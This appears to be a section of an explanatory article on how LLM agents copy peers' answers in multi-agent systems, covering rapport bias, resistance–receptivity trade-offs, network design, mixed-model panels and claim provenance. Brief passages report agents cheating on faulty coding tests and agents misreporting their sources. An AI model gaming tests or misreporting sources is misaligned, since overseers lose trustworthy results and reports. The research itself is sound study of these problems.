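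Models were more likely to switch to their peers' answer, right or wrong, when those peers had a history of agreeing with them. When peers gave a tempting wrong answer, Qwen2.5 14B kept 67.5% of its correct answers if the peers had never agreed with it before and 54.0% if they always had. When peers gave the correct answer, it corrected 67.1% of its mistakes if they had never agreed with it and 72.5% if they always had. The history records whether peers agreed with the model, not whether they were right, so a peer that had repeated the model's mistakes would also have gained influence over its answers.

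The five models tested had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Without any remedy, they averaged 57.1% accuracy alone and 52.4% with peers. Fine-tuning them on correct answers lowered these figures to 54.1% and 45.1%. Reinforcement learning worked best, raising accuracy to 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers. In this method, a model writes several answers to each question and training favours the correct ones. A prompt describing the model as confident and independent left accuracy with peers at about 52%, and prompting it to reflect and revise its answer lowered that accuracy to 48%.

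Reinforcement learning made the models better at answering questions, but peers still lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points. The trained models had also learned to reason before answering, which probably explains part of the improvement, since the standard prompt asked only for an answer.

On logic questions, training Qwen2.5 7B with peers present made it more accurate in a group but less accurate alone. The version trained without peers scored 84% alone and 65% with peers, while the version trained with them scored 77% alone and 74% with peers. The paper's final version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, adds that larger models resist peer influence better and can benefit from prompts alone, whereas smaller ones need carefully designed reinforcement learning.

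KAIROS is a harsh test because its peers are right only a third of the time on average. A model that is right more than half the time will usually lose accuracy by listening to them, so a method can score well just by making the model ignore its peers. A fair evaluation would also test the method with peers that are usually right.

### The price of resistance

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured resistance and receptivity in 23 open models by giving them questions with answers from four peers. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when all the peers give the same wrong answer. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when all the peers are right. The table shows the averages on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

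| Change to the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| One peer dissents with another wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| Focus only on the question | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Be a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| Switch only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
| Work through the question step by step | 77.5% | 61.8% |

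Apart from step-by-step reasoning, every method that raised resistance lowered receptivity, and the plotted results lie close to a single downward line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. The instruction to reconsider raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3.

For example, suppose an agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly on its own. Its four peers always agree with one another, are right 80% of the time and make errors unrelated to the agent's. The agent is right and the peers are wrong on 14 questions, while the peers are right and the agent is wrong on 24. With no added instruction, the agent switches to the wrong answer on 25.1% of the 14 and corrects 59.6% of the 24, so it ends with about 81 right answers. With the instruction to reconsider, it switches to the wrong answer on 17.2% of the 14 and corrects 44.3% of the 24, so it ends with about 78.

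If the peers are right only 20% of the time, the same instruction raises the agent's score from about 60 to 63. The two effects cancel out when the peers are right about 55% of the time. For an agent that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, they cancel out when the peers are right about 82% of the time. Whether to make an agent more resistant to its peers' answers therefore depends on how accurate the agent and its peers are.

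Hussain and Nielbo found that a dissenting peer with the correct answer reduced the share of right answers lost to the other peers' wrong answer from 22.8% to 15.3%, while a dissenter who was also wrong helped very little. Soffer and colleagues found no such benefit on average. When they replaced one of seven unlabelled wrong peers with a correct one, conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, which could be chance. The five of their 12 models that conformed more had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models conformed slightly less. Hussain and Nielbo used models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, so model size may explain the different results.

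To improve both its resistance to wrong peers and its receptivity to right ones, an agent needs some evidence about which peers are right. Step-by-step reasoning can provide it. On MMLU subjects where a model can work the answer out, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. On subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither significantly. On a set of hard science questions, where the models got only 37% right alone, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10, a trade-off much like that of the other methods.

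The experiment had no condition in which models reasoned without peers, so some models that corrected a hasty wrong answer might have done so by reasoning alone. The peers in these tests gave answers without explanations. The instruction to switch only for a specific reason might work better when peers give reasons that an agent can examine.

Training could also reward an agent for telling good persuasion from bad. A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) describes Holistic DPO, a method that trains models on a balance of examples where they should change their minds and examples where they should not. The work concerns persuasion by users, so its effect on copying between agents is not yet known.

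### Who sees whom

A designer can change whose answers the agents read without changing the agents themselves. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), groups of seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. In some groups, a central agent gathered the others' answers and decided. In others, agents exchanged answers with two to six neighbours until they agreed or ten rounds had passed.

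A formula outside the language model set each agent's next answer. It multiplied the agent's own stated confidence by a self-weight α and each neighbour's confidence by 1 − α, then picked the answer with the larger total. Suppose an agent is 80% confident that a claim is false and each neighbour is 70% confident that it is true. At α = 0.75, the total for the agent's answer is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. With two neighbours, the total for the opposing answer is 0.25 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the agent keeps its answer. With six, it is 0.25 × 6 × 0.7 = 1.05, so the agent switches. A self-weight that protects an agent from harmful copying in a sparse network may therefore be too low in a dense one.

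The table gives the accuracy of groups running GPT-4o, which scored 70% when it judged the claims without a group.

| Self-weight α | Central agent | Two neighbours each | Everyone sees everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 75% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 82% | 79% | 85% |
| 1 | 77% | 78% | 80% |
| No formula | 71% | 71% | 76% |

A self-weight (α) of 0.75 beat a self-weight of 1 for all three models in all seven networks, though often by only a point or two. Even at α = 1, the agents were not independent, because they still read their neighbours' answers before giving their own. At that setting, groups in which every agent saw all the others' answers agreed in about three rounds.

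Sparse networks, an obvious defence against cascades, were slower and less accurate here. At α = 0.75, GPT-4o agents with two neighbours needed 5.1 rounds to agree, compared with 3.4 when every agent saw all the others. However, Han and colleagues found that dense networks with low self-weights produced more errors that the whole group held with high confidence. A designer may accept a sparse network's lower average accuracy to avoid those errors, particularly if nobody will check the group's answer.

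In a group with a central agent, the choice of that agent matters most. In one mixed group, a central GPT-3.5 agent ended up agreeing with 81% of the answers from other GPT-3.5 agents and 69% of those from GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o answers were right more often. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the agent's own model, but it could also be that agents running the same model tend to reach the same answer anyway. Under either explanation, capable advisers did not make up for a weak central agent.

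### Mixing models

Models from different families make somewhat different mistakes, so a single error should be less likely to spread through a mixed group. But the weaker members have to be accurate enough for the group to outperform its best member. Suppose three agents vote and their errors are unrelated. If one is right 90% of the time and the others 80%, the vote is right 93% of the time. If the others are right only 70% of the time, the vote is right 87% of the time, and the best agent would do better alone.

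*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models and reports that a vote among different models was substantially more accurate than the best single member. Three models debating for three rounds did slightly worse than a vote over nine separate answers from the same models. Ability mattered more than variety, with accuracy averaging 93.7% in teams of strong models, 87.0% in medium teams and 75.6% in weak ones.

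Studies that let mixed groups debate are less encouraging. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse in six of eight comparisons than a team of only their better model. On hard arithmetic, Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7%, while Qwen agents debating alone scored 58.8%. Agents in mixed teams were also about as likely to give in to one another as agents in single-model teams. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed groups only occasionally beat the best single-model group. These results fit the voting study, because a debate exposes the stronger model to the weaker one's mistakes before anyone votes.

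*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) found that when one member of a panel was malicious, panels that mixed model families beat single-family panels in every setting. A company may therefore choose a mixed panel for protection, even if it performs slightly worse when no member is malicious.

The protection gained from using different models may weaken as models improve, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. It concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding their answers in sources.

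### Checking answers and tracing claims

An agent that can test an answer has less need to rely on how many other agents chose it. Suppose two agents have chosen A in the cascade model, so the odds that A is right are 49 to 9. A later agent runs a test that right answers pass 95% of the time and wrong ones pass 10% of the time. If A fails, the odds fall by a factor of 18, enough to outweigh three independent votes for A, and the chance that A is right drops from 84.5% to 23%. If A passes, the chance rises to 98%.

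Hussain and Nielbo recommend that agents run code or work out a proof before seeing their peers' answers, when the task allows. They expect that searching for sources or using other tools would also raise both resistance and receptivity, but they haven't tested this. Tests take time and computing power, and many questions can't be tested. Agents that run the same flawed test will also share its error. In the coding experiments, the faulty tests encouraged cheating, and warnings from teammates were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat.

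Agents that can't test a claim can at least record where it came from. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes that agents pass on each claim with its source, evidence and history, and a note of whether it is supported. In chains of five agents, this preserved the meaning of claims better than plain text did and reduced unsupported additions. With such a record, agents could have traced every mention of the AI Village's mailing list back to o3. The record doesn't verify claims or block false ones, so agents still have to act on what it shows.

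Telling a model that several reports share a source does not always change its judgment. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, two small models that judged news claims ignored a note that all the reports were reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the same information, whether it came as a note or a table.

A system can instead apply the discount itself before combining the reports. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a rule that counts reports from one origin with the formula Kohli used for a panel's effective votes. Five exact copies count as one report, and five reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7.

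Someone has to estimate the correlation, and the rule works only if the system knows which reports share an origin. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* cites an experiment in which differently worded passages seemed to corroborate one another and were missed by filters for near-duplicates. Agents may also misreport their sources, and the paper treats getting them to name their sources honestly as a separate problem from getting honest answers.

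Telling a model to count each source once is easier, but the result depends on how the model weighs evidence without the instruction. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, the instruction made estimates worse for the two models that obeyed it perfectly. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule's answer in only 165 of the same 744 cases, yet its estimates improved. Finding out whether the instruction helps a model therefore requires comparing its accuracy with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, not just checking that it obeys. The full comparison of four models on 2,976 cases cost $99.45.
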